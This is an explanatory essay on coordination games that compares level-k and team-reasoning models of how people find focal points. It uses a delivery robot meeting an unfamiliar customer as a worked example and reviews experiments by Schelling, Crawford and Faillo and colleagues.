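# Team reasoning or level-k: which model of human coordination an AI agent should assume with unfamiliar people

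## The coordination problem and the two accounts of how people solve it

In a coordination game, players do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination fits. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane play one when each chooses a side to pass on. An AI agent can face the same problem with a person. Suppose a delivery robot has to hand a parcel to a customer it has never met. The building has four entrances, neither can send the other a message, and they must go to the same entrance to make the handover. Both want the handover and neither cares where it happens. If each picked an entrance at random, they would meet one time in four. People often do much better than chance at such tasks, and the robot could too if it had a good model of how the customer will think.

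Economists have developed two such models. In level-k reasoning, each player assumes their partner thinks one step less far than they do and responds to the choice they expect from that partner. In team reasoning, each player asks which combination of choices is best for both and does their own part in it. The two models often predict the same entrance, which makes them hard to tell apart by watching people, but in some buildings they predict different ones.

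### Why game theory leaves the choice open

In game theory, a player's best response is the option that gives them the highest payoff, given what they expect the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why economists care about equilibria. If rational people all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, at least one of them will depart from it, making it false.

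When a game has a single equilibrium, this amounts to a forecast. But the parcel game has one equilibrium for each entrance, because whichever door the customer goes to, the robot does best to go there too. The payoffs give no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

The coordination problem remains even when the matching outcomes have unequal payoffs. Suppose a robot and a customer must meet for a handover at a building with two entrances. Meeting at the north door is worth 10 to each, meeting at the south door is worth 6 to each, and missing each other is worth nothing. This is a Hi-Lo game, a coordination game with identical interests in which one matching outcome is better for both players than another. Meeting at the south door is Pareto-dominated, which means that some other outcome leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is still a Nash equilibrium,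 because a player who expects the other at the south door gets 6 by going there and nothing by going north. Going north is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other will go north with a probability above 6/16, or 0.375. Best-response reasoning therefore doesn't settle where to go, because each player's best choice depends on where they expect the other to go, and the other faces the same problem.

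In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the principle of payoff dominance to close this gap. Under this principle, rational players reject any equilibrium that another equilibrium Pareto-dominates. It gives the natural answer in the two-door building, but it does not follow from best-response reasoning, so Harsanyi and Selten had to add it to the theory. It also does not help players choose among four equally good entrances. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, describe the remaining problem as a puzzle about real players, who are often remarkably successful at coordinating. A solution has to explain how they coordinate and which equilibrium they reach.

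### Focal points

People coordinate partly by using labels, which are features of an option that do not affect payoffs, such as its name, colour or position. A focal point is a solution that people settle on without talking because it stands out to all of them.

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the best-known example, found in the later edition (Schelling, 1980), he asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City. Neither person had been told where to go, and they had no prior understanding and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon as the time. When Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When he asked them to tick the same one of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 ticked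 the top left corner.

Schelling called the sample unscientific and suspected that the New York result reflected the respondents' location in New Haven, Connecticut. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview with Steelman (2005), he explained that many of them were Yale students in the 1950s, when most men and women in New England attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. When Schelling put the question to students in later years, they almost never gave that answer, so a robot that had learned where strangers meet in New York from the 1950s replies would wait at the booth while those students went elsewhere.

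An option stands out partly by being the only one of its kind. Schelling tried several versions of a puzzle in which two parachutists with identical maps must find each other. When the map had one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so would all have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. A house may be no more striking than a crossroads, but people who chose the house didn't have to guess which one.

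Some game theorists use "focal point" for whatever equilibrium players end up on. Faillo and colleagues object that this usage gives the term no explanatory value. The objection also matters in practice, because a robot has to identify the focal point before the customer moves.

### Two ways to stop the regress

Schelling also saw why prediction alone cannot solve the coordination problem. If a man loses his wife in a department store, he cannot just predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. The two accounts stop this regress in different ways.

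Level-k reasoning starts with a naive "level-0" player, who ignores the partner and either chooses at random or picks what stands out. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and the chain ends after a limited number of steps. In one guessing game, for example, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is about 50, so a level-1 player says 33 and a level-2 player says 22. In the only equilibrium everybody says 0, and the limit on steps can explain why people guess well above that.

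Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson set out this approach in 1994 and Rosemarie Nagel in 1995. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy, a variant in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In the New York example, if people who give the matter no thought tend to go to Grand Central, a level-1 player goes there to meet them, and a level-2 player goes there to meet the level-1 player. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) write in *Explaining Focal Points* that, on this view, coordination rests on common beliefs about people's "pre-reflective inclinations". A designer who adopts the account therefore has to get level 0 right, because every higher level builds on it.

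A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the players taken together, and does their part in it. This avoids the regress, because nobody starts by predicting what the other person will do. D. H. Hodgson in 1967 and Donald Regan in 1980 first proposed the idea as a way of formalising rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Robert Sugden developed it for game theory in 1993, and Michael Bacharach did so in 1999 and in a 2006 book. Team reasoning theorists generally accept that people reason this way only when they identify with the players as a group. It is an open question whether a customer would identify with a group made up of themselves and a delivery robot.

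In team reasoning, labels matter because they give the pair more rules to choose from. A rule of picking any entrance succeeds one time in four, while a rule of picking the entrance that stands out succeeds nearly always if the same entrance stands out to both people. Choosing between these rules is like choosing between the north and south doors in the Hi-Lo game, with the second rule as the high option.

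Schelling told Steelman a story that sounds closer to team reasoning than to level-k. On a drive across the United States, he and two college friends lost one another in San Antonio. Afterwards, without discussing it, each spent an afternoon working out where they should meet if it happened again in any city. All three chose the main post office. They wanted a place that every city had exactly one of, that any police officer could direct them to and that public transport served. These are requirements for a rule that would work for all three of them, and none concerns where a friend might go on impulse. This is only one anecdote, though, and a defender of level-k could reply that the post office was already on their minds because they were collecting their mail at main post offices along the way.

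Both accounts predict that people in the two-door building will go north. A level-1 player assumes their partner chooses at random, so they expect an average of 5 from the north door (half of 10) and 3 from the south door (half of 6), and go north. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to go north and does the same. A team reasoner sees that the pair does best if both go north, and does their part. In experiments with two-option Hi-Lo games, people almost always choose the better option, as both accounts predict, so this finding cannot show which kind of reasoning they used.

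Researchers have had to look for games where the accounts predict different choices, and the results have been mixed. Of two experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, one strongly supported team reasoning and the other, by their reading, supported cognitive hierarchy theory. But Faillo and colleagues describe the choices in the second experiment's Hi-Lo games as spread about evenly over the options, contrary to both theories. Sugden was an author of both papers. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, fairly conclude that people's ability to coordinate on focal points is well established but how they do it is not.

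### Measuring how well people match

To compare tasks, one needs a number for how often people succeed. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, used the coordination index, which is the chance that two different people, drawn at random from a group, have chosen the same option. If N people choose and mᵢ of them pick option i, the index is

c = Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The numerator is the number of ordered pairs of people who match, and the denominator is the number of all ordered pairs. For Schelling's heads and tails, the fraction is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722, or about 0.75.

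The c of 0.75 for heads and tails is hard to compare with results from tasks that have more options, because random choice would give 0.5 with two options and about 0.06 with sixteen. The normalised index corrects for this by dividing c by the rate that random choice would produce, which is the same as multiplying c by the number of options. A value of 1 means that people match no more often than chance. Heads and tails scores about 1.5, out of a possible 2. For the sixteen squares, the votes that Schelling reports put c somewhere between 0.37 and 0.45, which is lower than 0.75 but gives a normalised index between about 5.9 and 7.2. Relative to chance, people were far better at choosing the same square than at choosing the same side of a coin.

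Both versions describe how well people coordinate with one another. An agent that knew the distribution of the group's choices could do better by always picking the most popular one. Two random members of Schelling's sample match on heads or tails 75 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that always says heads matches 86 per cent of the members and one that always says tails matches 14 per cent.

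### What the designer has to decide

Designers will seldom have a record of how people chose in the exact task, so the agent has to predict their choices from a model. The agent must cooperate well at its first meeting with a partner it did not train with, a problem machine-learning researchers call zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, and *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) includes new humans as well as new machines among the partners.

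The two models predict different choices in a third building. It has two side doors where a handover is worth 10 to each party, neither of which is labeled in a way that stands out, and a back door where a handover is worth 9 to each. A level-1 customer expects the other party to choose a door at random, so all three doors are equally likely to match and the customer goes to a side door for the higher payoff. A team-reasoning customer notices that the pair has no way to agree on a side door, so aiming for 10 would succeed only half the time and yield 5 on average. The customer therefore goes to the back door, which yields 9 for certain.

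A robot that assumes team reasoning always meets the team-reasoning customer and never meets the level-1 customer. A robot that assumes level-k reasoning goes to a side door, where it has an even chance of meeting the level-1 customer and never meets the team reasoner. The robot gets no credit for a missed meeting, even if its door would have been right for a different kind of person.

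## Working out what each account predicts for a given game

A designer can work out by hand the predictions for the building with two side doors worth 10 and a back door worth 9, and the same steps apply to larger games. A level-k prediction requires the payoffs, a rule for how level 0 chooses and an estimate of how many people reason at each level. A team-reasoning prediction requires the payoffs, the labels both players will recognise and a way to score outcomes for the pair. Both methods predict how often people will choose each door.

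### Computing the level-k prediction

The level-k calculation starts from the probability that a level-0 player chooses each option. The designer finds the option with the highest average payoff against that player, splits ties evenly, and repeats the step for each higher level. Finally, the designer weights each level's choice by the share of people who reason at that level.

When a mismatch pays nothing, the average payoff of a door is its payoff times the chance that the partner goes there. Level-k modellers assume by default that level 0 chooses at random, so each door has a one-in-three chance. A level-1 player therefore expects 3.33 from either side door and 3 from the back door, and goes to a side door. Level-1 players have no reason to prefer one side door over the other, so half go to each. A level-2 player therefore expects 5 from either side door and nothing from the back door,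 and also picks a side door at random. Every higher level makes the same calculation.

A player who believes their partner is fully rational can't consistently assume that the partner is equally likely to choose either option. *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) shows why with the Hi-Lo game. Suppose a player makes that assumption and concludes that the better option is the rational choice. If this argument were valid, the partner could follow it too and would choose the better option for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Level-k theorists avoid the contradiction by not assuming that players think each other equally rational. A level-1 player believes that the partner doesn't reason at all, which is usually false.

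### How many people reason at each level

For the shares of the levels, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, use a Poisson distribution. It has a single parameter, τ (tau), which is the average number of steps of reasoning that people take. The share of people who take k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The ratio of people at step k to people at step k − 1 is τ/k, so it falls as k rises. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory, since a player at step k must also do all the calculations of the lower steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22 per cent of people take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, 13 per cent take three and 7 per cent take more. This one-parameter form fitted almost as well as a version with seven free parameters in four of the five data sets used to compare them.

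In the cognitive hierarchy, a player at step k knows the relative shares of all the lower steps but does not realise that anyone reasons as far as they do. Their belief about the share of partners at a lower step h is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

With τ = 1.5, a player at step 2 thinks that 40 per cent of partners are at step 0 and 60 per cent at step 1. In the three-door building, this player expects the partner at each side door with probability 0.43 (0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/2) and at the back door with probability 0.13. The average payoffs are 4.3 and 1.2, so the player goes to a side door, as in ordinary level-k. Faillo and colleagues point out that the two models agree in any game of this kind where each player can get more from one of the paired options than from the third.

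Only step-0 players reach the back door, and only a third of them do, so the predicted share is e^(−τ)/3, or about 7 per cent when τ is 1.5. Some level-k modellers assume that level 0 exists only in the minds of level-1 players, which makes the predicted share zero. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for some 60 games and found a median of 1.55, with half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. Across that range, the predicted share falls only from about 13 to 4 per cent.

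The number of partners can matter more. Camerer and colleagues consider a game with a safe option that always pays x, which is less than 1, and a risky option that pays 1 if everyone chooses it and nothing otherwise. A level-1 player with one random partner takes the risk if x is below 0.5. With two random partners, the chance that both choose the risky option is one in four, so the same player takes the risk if x is below 0.25. If x is 0.4, level-k players take the risk in pairs but choose the safe option in groups of three. Team reasoners who trust one another to reason the same way take the risk in both cases.

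### Choosing a rule for level 0

Camerer and colleagues call the random level 0 a "placeholder assumption", and they also had a statistical reason for it. Because level 0 chooses every option with some probability, the model never gives an observed choice a probability of zero, and a single zero would make the likelihood of the whole data set zero. But a random level 0 ignores labels, so the model cannot explain why people meet at Grand Central.

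Some theorists have therefore assumed that level 0 tends to choose whatever has the most salient label. Suppose the back door has a large sign over it, and a level-0 player goes there with probability p and to each side door with probability (1 − p)/2. A level-1 player then expects 9p from the back door and 10 × (1 − p)/2, or 5(1 − p), from a side door. The back door is better if p is above 5/14, or about 0.357. If level 0 chose at random, p would be 0.333. If the sign raises p by two and a half percentage points, every player from level 1 up switches from the side doors to the back door, and level-k makes the same prediction as team reasoning.

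In 2008 Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich proposed a rule that uses both payoffs and labels. As Faillo and colleagues describe it, level-0 players favour the option with the most salient payoff and use labels only to break ties. Crawford and his colleagues did not define payoff salience in general, but on the most natural reading these level-0 players behave like level-1 players who face a random partner. In this game they would go to a side door whatever hung over the back door. If one of the side doors were bright red, they would go to that one, and so would all higher-level players. Without salient labels the rule gives the same predictions as the default, except that nobody chooses at random.

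### Computing the team-reasoning prediction

To work out what team reasoning predicts, the designer lists the joint plans that the players could actually follow, scores each by its group payoff and finds the plan with the highest score. The prediction is that each player will do their part in that plan. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that each player can be confident the other will do their part if a single plan is best and it is common knowledge that both identify with the group and want the highest group payoff.

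Listing the plans is most of the work. The side doors are interchangeable, meaning that payoffs alone do not distinguish them, so two strangers cannot follow the plan "both go to the left side door." The idea goes back to *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990), which studied players with identical preferences who meet repeatedly. It showed how uncertainty about the partner's response limits the ways these players can coordinate their choices.

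That leaves the back door, with a payoff of 9, and a random side door, with an average payoff of 5. The players could also mix the two by going to the back door with some probability b. The average payoff is then 9b² + 5(1 − b)², which is highest when b is 1, so always going to the back door is still the best plan. Choosing among all three doors at random gives an average of only 3.22.

Players who meet again can use a first success as a label. Crawford and Haller analyse examples in which players use precedents as focal points. Suppose a robot and a customer expect ten handovers. They could start by each picking a side door at random, then keep to the same door if they match and use the back door from then on if they miss. This yields 100 half the time and 81 otherwise, an average of 90.5, against 90 for using the back door throughout. With fewer than nine handovers, using the back door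 throughout is better.

Whether options are interchangeable can depend on whether the players are interchangeable too. Suppose one side door pays the robot 10 and the customer 9, the other pays the robot 9 and the customer 10, and the back door pays 9 to each. Two anonymous players cannot tell the side doors apart, and Faillo and colleagues deliberately kept their subjects in that position by referring to them only as "you" and "the other". But a robot and a customer know which of them is which, so they can follow the plan "go to the door that pays the customer more". Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) point out that, in general, one cannot establish which options are symmetric without also establishing which players are. They find that Crawford and Haller's definition is sufficient for two-player matching games in which the players have the same interests, but not for games in general.

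### Scoring a plan for the pair

When both players get the same payoff from every outcome, the only open question is how the pair feels about risk. Faillo and colleagues assume that the group payoff is symmetric, increasing and weakly concave in the players' payoffs. In other words, it doesn't matter which player gets which amount, more for either player is better, and the pair never prefers a gamble to its average payoff for certain, or an unequal split to an equal split of the same total. On these assumptions, an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth no more to the pair than a certain 5. The back door is best for the group unless the group likes risk a great deal.

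Theorists of team reasoning disagree about how to define the group's payoff when the players' interests diverge. Michael Bacharach used the average of the players' payoffs in an early example, and later suggested that a group would prefer any outcome better for somebody and worse for nobody, and would also care about fairness. Robert Sugden rejects the average, as Gold explains, because a higher average can leave one member worse off than if they had reasoned alone. He holds that people team-reason to gain together, so every member has to benefit. The dispute does not affect the parcel handovers where both sides earn the same.

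### How strong a label has to be

If something does distinguish the side doors, the players can follow another plan: go to whichever side door stands out more. Suppose that one of them is slightly wider, and that each player independently sees it as the more noticeable with probability q, where q is above one half. The players match if both choose the wider door, which has probability q², or if both choose the narrower one, which has probability (1 − q)². The plan is at least as good as the back door if

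10 [q² + (1 − q)²] ≥ 9.

Expanding the bracket gives 2q² − 2q + 1 ≥ 0.9, or q² − q + 0.05 ≥ 0. For q above one half, this requires q to be at least (1 + √0.8)/2, or about 0.947. Roughly 95 people in 100 must therefore read the label the same way before a 10 becomes the better plan. At q = 0.8, a fairly strong label by everyday standards, the pair would match 68 per cent of the time and average 6.8. A risk-averse pair would need an even higher q.

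The threshold falls quickly as the certain option gets worse. If the back door's payoff is a fraction r of the side doors' payoff, and r is at least one half, the threshold is q = (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. This is about 0.89 for a back door worth 8 and about 0.72 for one worth 6. If the back door is worth 5 or less, any shared label is enough.

Faillo and colleagues used this calculation to check whether screen position could have served as a label in their experiment, where subjects chose among three circles. When the paired options were on the left and right, 62.8 per cent of those who chose one of them chose the left. Two people from that group would match only 53.3 per cent of the time, far below the 90 per cent needed to justify giving up the 9.

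Level-k players can coordinate on a much weaker label. If level 0 follows labels and goes to the wider door even slightly more often than to each of the others, that door has the highest average payoff for level 1, and everybody above level 0 goes there. The table shows where a team reasoner and players at level 1 and above would go in three versions of the building.

| What stands out | Level 0 random | Level 0 follows labels | Level 0 follows payoffs, then labels | Team reasoning |
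|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either side door | Either side door | Either side door | Back door |
| One side door | Either side door | That side door | That side door | Back door, unless q reaches about 0.95 |
| The back door | Either side door | Back door, if level 0 goes there more than 35.7% of the time | Either side door | Back door |

### Partners who may not team-reason

Bacharach's version drops the assumption, used so far, that the partner is also a team reasoner. Each player identifies with the group with probability ω (omega), and a player who identifies with the group knows ω. The team reasoner scores each plan by its average group payoff, allowing for the chance that either player will not follow it.

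Bacharach wanted to explain behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Gold's calculation, the group payoff is 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect and u if only one cooperates. If u is zero or more, a team reasoner cooperates however small the proportion of team reasoners, ω, is. If u is negative, cooperating is the better plan only when ω is at least 2u/(2u − 1). With u = −0.5, for example, at least half of the players must be team reasoners.

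The same method works for the doors once the designer specifies what the other people do. Suppose they reason like level-1 players and pick a side door at random. The plan "team reasoners go to the back door" yields 9 if both players are team reasoners and 5 on average if neither is. If only one is, they miss each other. The average is

9ω² + 5(1 − ω)².

If team reasoners go to a side door instead, everybody chooses a side door at random and the average is 5. The back door is better only if ω is above 5/7 (about 0.71). When ω is 0.6, a team reasoner will therefore go to a side door, and an observer could not tell them from a level-1 player.

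In Sugden's version, team reasoners act on the plan only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will also do their part. At an ω of 0.8, Bacharach's team reasoner goes to the back door despite the risk of waiting there alone, while Sugden's lacks that assurance and reasons individually instead. A designer who adopts team reasoning has to choose between these versions, because customers may well doubt that a robot is reasoning as part of a team with them.

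### Whether either account can be made to fit anything

Critics of level-k complain that a modeller can pick whichever level 0 gives the right answer. In the example of the sign over the back door, raising p only from 0.33 to 0.36 reverses the prediction. Faillo and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a modeller counts any departure from standard game theory as naive. Level 0 could then consist of team reasoners, and the higher levels would copy them. Level-k would then "explain" team reasoning, but only by becoming trivial.

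Modellers can be tempted to adjust their assumptions about level-0 players to fit the data. In three of the games that Camerer and colleagues analysed, many people chose the equilibrium option, which the model's players would never reach, however many steps of reasoning they took. The researchers acknowledged that the model fails badly in these games and left them out when estimating a common τ for that data set. They also noted that they could fix the problem by letting some level-0 players choose the equilibrium option.

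Defenders can reply by fixing level 0 before looking at the data. They can assume a uniform random level 0, but this ignores labels. They can also measure level 0 separately by asking people to pick one of several options when nothing depends on the choice, as Bardsley and colleagues did. The evidence from this second approach has been unfavorable to level-k, since people sometimes coordinate on options that they would not pick for their own sake. For example, a label with uniquely negative associations often works as a focal point, though one might expect somebody with no reason to prefer either to pick a smiling face over a sad one. Crawford and others read this evidence differently. In any case, a measured level 0 helps a designer only if it carries over to tasks where nobody has measured it.

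A similar complaint applies to the group payoff in team reasoning. Gold notes that the basic idea doesn't constrain what the group wants, and that virtually any reasoning can be represented as maximising some function. Bacharach proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that groups prefer outcomes that harm nobody, but he allowed that a group's objective might require some members to make sacrifices, as in nationalist movements. If a modeller can choose the objective after seeing what people did, the theory rules out very little.

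The reply is stronger for team reasoning than for level 0, at least when both players earn the same. When the 10s are interchangeable, team reasoners choose the 9 under every group payoff that satisfies Faillo and colleagues' assumptions. The prediction can therefore fail, and it did, since only 13.5 per cent of their subjects chose the 9.

Team reasoning gives the modeller more freedom over which plans to include. A modeller can say that people saw a label that made one of the 10s a workable plan, or that they failed to notice that the 10s were interchangeable. Some theorists allow for naive team reasoners, who aim for a 10 without seeing the difficulty, and sophisticated ones, who anticipate them. Naive team reasoners go to a side door just as level-1 players do, so by the earlier arithmetic, sophisticated players will join them once naive players make up more than two sevenths of the population.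 Faillo and colleagues accept that a model of this kind could account for the main patterns in their results, but object that it would not explain why, in other experiments, people make less use of focal points when their interests conflict.

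## How behaviour changes with the payoffs

The same person can behave like a team reasoner in one game and like a level-k reasoner in the next, depending largely on the payoffs. Even small changes in payoffs can matter; in one experiment, an extra euro for one of the two players raised the share of people choosing an option from 6 to 69 per cent. A robot that knows what each meeting place is worth to itself and to the customer can use those payoffs to choose its model of the customer before it sets off.

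### Salient labels and small inequalities

Schelling expected focal points to survive a mild conflict of interest, because a rational player can accept the smaller share if the focal point leads to it. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this. In an unpaid pilot, people in Chicago chose between the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. The instructions (reproduced in a web appendix) asked them to imagine playing with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student, where the players would earn something only if both picked the same building.

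When each building was worth 100 to both players, 90 per cent chose Sears Tower, so two random people would match 82 per cent of the time. Crawford and colleagues then made Sears Tower worth 100 to the first player and 101 to the second, and the AT&T Building worth 101 to the first and 100 to the second. Only 61 per cent of first players and 58 per cent of second players chose Sears Tower, and the match rate fell to 52 per cent. When the 101s were raised to 110, the match rate was 50 per cent, no better than chance. These figures come from *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013), a survey of level-k research.

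Faillo and colleagues argue that the one-point difference in payoffs made people less likely to use the label when they reasoned about what to do. The difference cannot have made Sears Tower less famous, and they argue that it didn't make the other building stand out either.

Crawford and colleagues also ran paid games with two options labelled X and Y, where X stood out more. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the first player's payoff in dollars, then the second player's.

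| Payoffs at X | Payoffs at Y | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| 5, 5.10 | 5.10, 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Most people in both roles chose the option that was better for their partner when the payoffs differed by ten cents, and the option that was better for themselves when the difference was a dollar or more. Both patterns led to mismatched choices.

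Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal with a level-k model in which level-0 players lean towards the option that pays them more. Suppose they choose it with probability p. A first player at level 1 then expects the second player to choose X with probability p, because X pays the second player more. Choosing X earns the first player 5p on average, and choosing Y earns h(1 − p), where h is the first player's payoff at Y. X is therefore the better choice if

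p > h / (h + 5).

The threshold is 0.505 when h is 5.10, 0.545 when h is 6 and 0.667 when h is 10. If p is 0.53, level-1 players choose their partner's favourite when the payoffs differ by ten cents and their own when they differ by a dollar. The model fits this reversal only if p is between 0.505 and 0.545. There must also be more people at level 1 than at level 2, since level-2 players do the opposite of level-1 players. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri acknowledge that the restrictions on level 0 are largely untested, and that researchers estimated its parameters from the same decisions the model is meant to explain.

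Team reasoning has more trouble with these results. If both players follow the label in the ten-cent game, each earns at least $5, compared with about $2.50 on average if both choose at random, so a team reasoner should choose X. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri object that the theory hardly applies here, because once payoffs differ by more than a negligible amount, there is rarely a rule that would be best for every player if everyone used it. Judging outcomes by their value to the group avoids this objection, but we would then need to explain why a ten-cent difference led people to abandon X.

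Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people coordinate on the salient label more often when payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when payoffs were asymmetric.

A robot could have done better in the X-Y games than the people did. As first player, its best choice with the ten-cent difference was Y, its own favourite, which 72 per cent of second players chose. With the one-dollar difference, its best choice was X, its partner's favourite, which 61 per cent of them chose. As second player, it should also have chosen its own favourite when the difference was ten cents and its partner's when it was a dollar. This pattern may not generalise, because the best choice depends on the strength of the label. In the skyscraper game with the one-point difference, a robot in either role would have done best by choosing Sears Tower.

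### Compromises that stand out

A two-option game has no neutral alternative. In their "pie games", Crawford and colleagues offered players three options drawn as slices of a pie, two in one colour and one in another. The table shows the payoffs in four of these games, with the first player's payoff first in each bracket.

| Slices in the shared colour | Slice in its own colour | Share choosing that slice |
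|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) and (5, 6) | (5, 5) | 90% |
| (10, 5) and (5, 10) | (5, 5) | 83% |
| (6, 5) and (5, 6) | (7, 5) | 29% |
| (6, 7) and (7, 6) | (7, 5) | 7% |

Team reasoning predicts the distinctive slice in all four games, because anonymous players have no way to agree on one of the other two. The 90 per cent result is strong evidence for this kind of reasoning, because a level-1 player in that game chooses the slice that pays them 6, and players at higher levels have no reason to choose the distinctive slice either. In the game with the 10s, 83 per cent gave up some payoff for certainty, choosing a slice that gave the pair 10 in total when the other slices gave 15.

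The 29 per cent game differs from the 90 per cent game only in that the first player gets 7 rather than 5 at the distinctive slice. This makes the plan better for the pair without hurting either player, yet most people stopped following it. If the group payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs, the distinctive slice's advantage over a random choice between the other two rises from 4.5 to 6.5.

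Level-k does not fit the 29 per cent game well either. If level 0 chooses at random, a level-1 first player chooses the slice that pays them 7, and a level-1 second player chooses the slice that pays them 6. At level 2 these choices swap, so at every level above 0 the model predicts that half of the players will choose the distinctive slice.

Players can coordinate on an equal compromise even when it has no distinctive colour. Faillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Zoë Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen (2016) in which two options paid (6, 7) and (7, 6) and a third paid both players the same amount. Everyone chose the third option when it paid each player 6.5 or 6. When it paid 5, which was worse for both players than either alternative, 77.8 per cent still chose it.

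Even when every option pays the same, people may not pick the odd one out. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) paid students $5 each for matching on one of three names. The Chinese city of Tianjin was chosen by 64 per cent of students when the other two names were obscure American presidents, but by only 22 per cent when they were Lincoln and Washington. A robot therefore has to consider how well known the options are, even when their payoffs are equal.

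### Eighteen games without useful labels

In 2014, Faillo and colleagues had 126 undergraduates at the University of Trento play 18 games to find out which payoff features change how people reason. Each game offered three circles of the same colour, two with identical or mirror-image payoffs and a third with different payoffs. Payoffs were in euros, and two players who chose different circles got nothing. The students received no feedback between games and were paid for one game drawn at random at the end.

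Team reasoning predicts the third option in every game. A prediction counted as correct if significantly more than a third of students chose the predicted option, which is a low bar because random choice would produce a third. Team reasoning passed in eleven games and level-k in twelve. Both failed in two games, where the third option paid one player more than any other option did and the other player less.

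The two accounts make opposite predictions in nine of the games. In the last column of the table, a high share supports team reasoning and a low share supports level-k.

| Paired options | Third option | Share choosing the third |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 7) | 1.6% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 8) | 5.6% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 8) | 11.9% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 13.5% |
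| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (10, 9) | 15.1% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 8) | 43.7% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 9) | 69.0% |
| (12, 9) and (9, 12) | (11, 10) | 69.0% |
| (11, 9) and (9, 11) | (10, 10) | 88.9% |

Before running the experiment, Faillo and colleagues made three conjectures about what helps or hinders team reasoning. One was that people team-reason more readily when the third option pays both players the same, because it is easier to do one's part in a plan that benefits everyone equally. The results strongly support this. When the paired options paid (10, 9) and (9, 10), changing the third option from (9, 8) to (9, 9) raised its share of choices from 5.6 to 69 per cent. The share rose in all six comparisons that tested this conjecture, and five of the increases were statistically significant.

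Another conjecture was that people team-reason less when the third option is no better for either player than either of the paired options, because some may not realise that the best plan for strangers can be the option that looks worst. All four comparisons showed significant differences in the predicted direction. When the third option paid (10, 10), 88.9 per cent chose it over (11, 9) and (9, 11), where one player would be worse off. When it paid (8, 8), worse for both players than (10, 9) or (9, 10), only 43.7 per cent chose it.

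What people write also gives some evidence of this. Faillo and colleagues describe a study by Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski (2015), who had players of coordination games send messages recommending a choice and inferred their reasoning from the texts. Very few messages mentioned the difficulty of coordinating on one of two interchangeable options. So if a robot goes to the back door because the two side doors are interchangeable, many customers may not have noticed the problem it is trying to solve.

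The remaining conjecture was that equal payoffs in the paired options discourage team reasoning, so making those payoffs unequal should send more people to the third option. The share choosing the third option rose significantly in two comparisons, fell significantly in two and hardly changed in one. In both cases where it fell, the third option's payoffs were also unequal, which suggests that inequality in the paired options sends more people to the third option only when it is fairer. Two further games, in which every option paid the two players a total of 21, support this reading. When the paired options paid (12, 9) and (9, 12) and the third paid (11, 10), 69 per cent chose the third, compared with only 19.8 per cent when the paired options paid (11, 10) and (10, 11) and the third paid (12, 9).

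In a regression on all 18 games, with other factors held constant, a student was about 26 percentage points more likely to choose the third option when its payoffs were equal, and about 13 points less likely when the payoffs in the paired options were equal.

Explaining these results with level-k players who dislike unequal outcomes requires an assumption that Faillo and colleagues find implausible. In the game with (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), a level-1 player would have to prefer 9 for both players to 10 for themselves and 9 for their partner, giving up a euro just to avoid being ahead.

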